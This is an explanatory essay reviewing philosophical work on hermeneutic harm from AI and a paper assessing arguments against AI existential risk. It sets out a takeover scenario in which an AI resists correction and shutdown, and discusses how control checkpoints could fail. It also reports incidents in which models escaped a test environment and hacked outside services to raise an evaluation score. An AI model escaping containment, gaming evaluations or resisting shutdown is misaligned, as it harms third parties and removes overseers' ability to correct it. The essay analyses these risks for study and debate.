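*Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) describes a fictional case in which an autonomous weapon over a city identifies an enemy leader in a crowd. The weapon has low confidence in the identification and high confidence that the people around him are civilians. It calculates that his value justifies an attack, and fires. The attack kills hundreds of people, but not the leader. Suppose one of the dead is a young woman whose brother wants to know who is to blame.

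A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous machine causes harm and it would be unjustified to hold anyone morally responsible for it. The usual reasoning, as given in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, is that the designers and users did not have enough control over the machine, or enough knowledge of what it would do, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible. Some philosophers reject the idea. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, consider it incoherent and write about "control gaps" instead.

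Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, turns from this dispute to the victims and asks how they can make sense of what has happened to them. His answer relies on reactive attitudes, which are people's responses to how others treat them, such as resentment, blame and gratitude. The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who had earlier objected to Russell's theory of descriptions. He contrasted these responses with an "objective attitude", which treats someone as a thing to manage rather than a person to hold to account. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* quotes Strawson's summary of the difference: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

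People adjust their reactive attitudes as they learn more. If the woman had died in a car crash, her brother might have hated the driver until he heard that the driver had suffered a heart attack at the wheel. If the driver had been drunk, the brother would have stayed angry, with good reason. Rebera argues that keeping or dropping attitudes in this way is an important part of how people make sense of harm.

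AI can disrupt it. The weapon chose its target, so it seems like something the brother could resent, but it had no malice and can offer no excuse. The officer who launched it did not choose the crowd. If the brother never works out what to feel or towards whom, he suffers what Rebera calls a hermeneutic harm (from the Greek for interpretation), a secondary harm on top of the loss of his sister. Rebera argues that this can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Even if an inquiry found the officer responsible, the brother might still be unable to connect that finding with a death that a machine chose.

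Fabio Tollon had already defended a view that counts against this in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022), arguing that the objective attitude is the appropriate one to take towards AI systems. If so, the brother should think of the weapon roughly as he would a landslide, and his difficulty comes from a mistake about what kind of thing killed his sister. But Rebera's claim is about what victims go through, and the brother can be in pain whether or not he is mistaken. Telling him that his resentment is inappropriate may not help him much.

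People may also find someone to blame more easily than the theory suggests. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the US, Japan and Germany in which participants were willing to hold humans responsible for harm that AI systems caused under their supervision. The brother could likewise direct his anger at a person, though that person might not deserve it. He may also react differently from the participants, who were judging a case in an experiment and had not lost a sister.

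In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the debate's usual worries about knowledge and control a red herring, because evidence from cognitive science shows that humans have similar problems with their own actions. This does little to weaken Rebera's argument, which doesn't depend on why responsibility is unclear, or even on whether it is unclear.

### Explanations that don't help

*Hidden Risks* extends the argument from responsibility gaps to AI in general. Lode Lauwaert is a philosopher at KU Leuven. Ann-Katrien Oimann wrote her thesis on moral responsibility for autonomous weapons in a joint doctorate track at KU Leuven and the academy, and is now an assistant professor at Tilburg University. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon had argued that the significance of the reactive attitudes is a key open question in the debate. Oimann and Lauwaert also co-wrote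 the paper on existential risk with five others.

Rebera and colleagues define hermeneutic harm as emotional and psychological pain that comes from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. They take their account of sense-making from psychology. People have general expectations about how the world works and how others should treat them. When something happens that doesn't fit, they can revise their understanding of the event (assimilation) or revise their expectations (accommodation). The brother might come to believe that the enemy leader was in the crowd, or he might decide that this is simply what war is like now. To make sense of the event, he needs his account to be coherent and lasting more than he needs it to be true. For some events, even "bad luck" can be enough of an explanation.

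When someone else did the harm, people are rarely satisfied without understanding the motives. Rebera and colleagues cite Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in South Africa under apartheid. She told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive".

The obvious remedy is explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Rebera and colleagues think it would help in many cases, but they consider a business owner whose bank uses AI to reject her loan application. In one version, the bank sends her an enormous data file that she can't interpret. In another, a human manager meets her, explains the reasons, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still doesn't get the loan, but she may be able to accept the decision, partly because the manager has treated her with respect.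 Rebera and colleagues doubt that an AI system could fully do what the manager does in that meeting.

The weapon is a harder case, since even a perfect explanation might not help. Suppose investigators show the brother exactly how the machine weighed the lives in the crowd against a small chance of killing an enemy leader. He now understands why it fired, but he can't accept that his sister's life was part of that calculation. The attack violated his expectation about how people ought to treat her, and more information doesn't change that.

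Rebera and colleagues consider the reply that the attack might have been justifiable. On one traditional doctrine, a soldier may sometimes cause civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend. They answer that the clash would remain, because it depends on the expectations people have, whether or not they ought to have them. Engineers could build weapons that follow stricter moral rules, but people disagree about ethics, so any set of rules will violate someone's expectations, and people under attack in war have no say in which rules the weapons follow.

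These replies support the claim that AI can cause hermeneutic harm even when it works as intended. The further claim that wider use of AI raises the risk depends on a comparison with what humans would have done. A human officer could have ordered the same strike after the same calculation, and banks turned people down without proper reasons long before they had AI. Humans murdered Mhlauli's father, and her family still did not know whom to forgive. A machine that records its calculations might leave relatives better informed than a secretive army would. The paper's best answer is that people can reasonably expect a human to understand what a life is worth, and can blame one who doesn't. This makes an increase in risk plausible, but the paper's five AI cases are invented, so they can't show how large it would be.

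Rebera and colleagues distinguish hermeneutic harm from epistemic injustice, in which people unfairly lack the information or concepts they need to understand their own experience. They think the two are related, but that the harm arises from a prolonged failure to resolve such an injustice. They leave the details open. Tollon's CV at the University of Edinburgh lists a forthcoming paper with Sasha Smit on both subjects.

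They suggest clearer lines of responsibility and official bodies that would offer victims therapeutic, legal or financial support, however the harm arose. They also warn against explanations designed mainly to comfort people, because these would make people easier to deceive.

### Epistemic virtues, from 2026

Rebera's newest project is EVIRAIN, short for "Epistemic Virtues for Integrating AI and Autonomous Systems in Military Contexts". Epistemic virtues are good habits of forming beliefs, such as intellectual humility. The Royal Military Academy lists the project as running from September 2026 to August 2030, with Dewyn as promotor and Rebera as researcher. It overlaps with the earlier project for more than a year.

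The academy's listing gives no research plan, but the paper with Wood indicates why Rebera is interested. Soldiers who work with AI may have to judge its assessment of whether an attack is proportionate. They need to know when the system's judgment is better than theirs, and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Rebera and Wood add that soldiers may also need to guard against undervaluing what their comrades tell them, especially comrades of lower rank. If the weapon over the city had reported to a human operator before firing, the people in the crowd would have depended on that operator to question a low-confidence identification, or to listen to a junior analyst who did.

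## The paper on popular arguments against AI existential risk, 2025 to 2026

Rebera's work on autonomous weapons was about harm to particular people, but in January 2025 he and six others posted a preprint on the possibility that AI might bring about the end of humanity. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) assesses three arguments that critics use, mostly in the media, to dismiss this possibility or play it down. It doesn't argue that AI will end humanity. *Ethics and Information Technology* published the paper online on 25 November 2025 and in its March 2026 issue.

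Torben Swoboda, of KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School, is the lead author, and he and Lauwaert are the corresponding authors. Rebera is listed fourth, between Lauwaert and Oimann, his co-authors on hermeneutic harm. The others are Bartlomiej Chomanski of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Carina Prunkl of Utrecht University, and Risto Uuk of KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The preprint doesn't indicate who wrote which part, so its claims should be attributed to all seven.

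Academics have written books and journal articles defending the idea that AI poses an existential risk, while critics have mostly replied in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, has called the topic a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues rewrite remarks like this as arguments with numbered premises and assess whether those arguments are valid and sound. They don't claim that any one critic holds a whole argument as stated. Setting out the premises makes the arguments easier to test, but a critic could reasonably complain of having to answer for premises that nobody put forward.

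They conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to set existential risk aside. This doesn't mean the risk is high, and they don't estimate it.

### Two ways AI could cause extinction

Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include near-extinction and a future where people can no longer make meaningful choices. The narrower definition fits the way most people argue about AI, but it leaves out some futures that almost everyone would want to avoid.

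The first pathway to extinction is misuse or accident. AI might help a small group make biological or chemical weapons that would otherwise take a team of experts. The AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people or have aims of its own. Nearly all of the paper's examples are of misuse.

The second pathway, which gets more attention in the literature, is that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. It usually involves superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The reasoning has five steps:

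1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to keep running, acquire resources and protect the goal from change, because these help it to succeed.
3. A system that can improve itself might get better at doing so each time, and quickly become superintelligent.
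4. When people notice that the system isn't doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists.
5. Because it is so much more capable than they are, it wins.

### The Distraction Argument

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so they examine whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

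| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily. Money could go to both kinds of problem |
| Tech executives dominate policy debates and push self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and others are prominent too | Probably not. Executives dominate in other industries, where they usually play risks down | It could, but businesses often resist regulation |
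| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence. Google took an image generator offline over biased and inaccurate pictures | Probably not. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting safety risks to regulators | To some extent, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes | The evidence is against it. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

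The paper is most convincing about investment, where critics have offered little reason to think that fear of extinction attracted more money than ChatGPT did. The evidence on companies and politicians is weaker. A company can stop its staff from talking to regulators and still prefer to discuss the distant future in public. The veto shows that the governor wasn't preoccupied with catastrophe, but California's legislature had already spent time passing the bill.

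Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there could be some distraction, though not necessarily a significant amount. This concession matters more than they suggest, because the conclusion they wrote on the critics' behalf doesn't require the distraction to be significant. Critics could also drop the claim that all four effects occur, since one would be enough. To judge how much distraction there is, the paper relies heavily on a blogger's 2023 review, which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and funding for ethics organisations, had grown or held steady.

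A better test appeared in April 2025. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most in the US and the rest in the UK. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People still thought the immediate harms more likely.

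The second experiment had one contrary result, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

The experiments support the paper's view as it applies to ordinary readers, though five headlines are very different from years of news coverage. They provide little evidence about the four effects in the table, which concern investors, executives, companies and politicians. A review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

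Focusing on extinction may hurt campaigners even if it distracts nobody. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long. People become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A group that spends its budget on extinction warnings may therefore win less support for any kind of AI regulation.

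Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that emphasising future dangers would be risky for AI companies, since it would probably bring more regulation. Events in 2026 make that less clear. When the AI company Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model for safety reasons. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the announcement evidently didn't deter them.

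### The Argument from Human Frailty

Another common view is that the real danger is people. AI does damage when someone designs it carelessly, believes the hype, uses it maliciously or regulates it badly, and all of this can happen without superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call the limitations behind such behaviour human frailties, and include the failings of organisations as well as individuals. They reconstruct the argument like this:

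1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty is involved.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are other good reasons to spend resources on reducing those frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

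The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

Premise 5 is the weak point, because a good reason to work on human failings isn't a reason to work on nothing else, and finding out which failings matter may require studying takeover scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Human frailty played a part, since people chose the goal and built the test environment. But engineers are unlikely to secure such an environment properly unless they have first considered that the model inside might try to get out.

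Swoboda and colleagues argue that anyone who defends premise 5 by saying that money is limited has to show that working on both problems is too expensive. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives a reason to put the burden of proof on that defender. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk to accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

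Price's principle is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how much to spend, and someone with a sufficiently terrible story could use it to justify almost anything. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who thinks those probabilities are guesswork has less reason to accept his reply.

Premise 1 has a different problem. Suppose several research teams independently publish harmless results that together make a dangerous system possible. No team was reckless, but the defender can say that somebody combined the results without enough care, or that the teams should have talked to one another, and that these are frailties too.

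Swoboda and colleagues think these replies have merit. But if all such cases count as frailty, so does every harm caused by technology, and "reduce human frailty" means little more than "avoid mistakes". To make the advice useful, the defender has to propose specific measures, such as a safety review before anyone combines certain results. Choosing the right measures may require research into how the disaster would happen, the same research that premise 5 was supposed to make unnecessary.

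Premise 2 deserves more criticism than it gets. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but nobody makes houses safer by removing it. Even if extinction requires human frailty, people might be unable to reduce that frailty enough. Swoboda and colleagues raise this as a general concern, noting that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong, and that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a dangerous superintelligence. This supports caution, but it is also a reason to be less confident in research on takeover scenarios, which depends on the judgment of the same experts.

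### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Some critics accept that superintelligence might arrive with goals that conflict with human values, but think people would have several chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice is simply not to build a dangerous one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that AI would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, which is a long way off. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the threat and turn the computers off. (He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.)

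Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints. One comes before superintelligence exists, when people decide whether to build it. The other four come afterwards, when people decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down.

They have little confidence in the later four. A superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade better than people do, so it could probably get what it needed without their permission, and it would expect them to try to switch it off.

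This relies heavily on the definition. As Richards pointed out, greater intelligence doesn't by itself produce electricity or chips. The sharp division into before and after also leaves out dangerous systems that people can still stop. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A switch like that might be useless against a superintelligence but still very useful against earlier systems.

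The paper also considers the later checkpoints one at a time, although several weak barriers can be fairly strong together. Cappelen and colleagues compare layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes line up. If each of the four later checkpoints independently had a 50% chance of working, all four would fail only one time in 16. But they probably wouldn't be independent, because a system that could outwit people at one checkpoint could probably outwit them at the others. Swoboda and colleagues may therefore still be right to expect little from these checkpoints.

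They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but it assumes that people would recognise they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to make sure nobody did. AI models sometimes gain abilities that their developers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger.

The argument also has a logical gap, because it moves from people having an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger to their being able to prevent it. Even that conclusion is modest, since people who are able to prevent the danger may still fail to do so.

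### The pauses of 2026

As evidence about cooperation, the paper cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a pause in developing more powerful AI. No leading AI lab joined the pause, and labs went on to develop more powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues see no good reason to expect labs to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest if they couldn't agree to stop while the economic benefits of generative AI were still limited.

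Since then, two of the leading labs have paused some of their work:

- In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune.
- By 2 September, Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported.
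- From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to ABC News.

These pauses were much smaller than the one the letter asked for. Each company paused alone, for weeks instead of months, and continued other work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the November delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

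Still, the pauses are some evidence against the paper's pessimism. The labs stopped even though they had far more money at stake than in 2023. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, so companies don't always wait for something to go wrong. The OpenAI cases give less reason to think people will recognise danger in time, since the company stopped only after its models had got out.

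The pauses are weaker evidence about cooperation. Axios says the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be safer if they all slowed down, but any lab that slows down alone loses ground. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement may be difficult. The labs would also need a credible way to show one another that they had slowed down.

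### The criticisms the paper doesn't test

Critics could fairly object that none of the three arguments directly challenges the idea that AI might take over. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people could ban it, its goals could turn out to be harmless, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The Checkpoints Argument covers bans and disabling. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, but they don't test her doubt as an argument. They don't test the argument from scientific barriers either.

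They also don't examine the five steps towards a takeover as strictly as they examine the critics' premises. Others have looked more closely at this reasoning. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises the chain from self-improving AI to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to identify unstated assumptions behind AI existential risk. Neither appears to be a reply to the paper, which doesn't seem to have drawn a direct published response so far.

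A critic who takes this approach still has a lot to prove. Suppose that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five is then about one in three, which is well below 80% but still far above Price's limit of one in 10 million. The critic would need either strong evidence that at least one step is close to impossible or good reasons to reject Price's standard.
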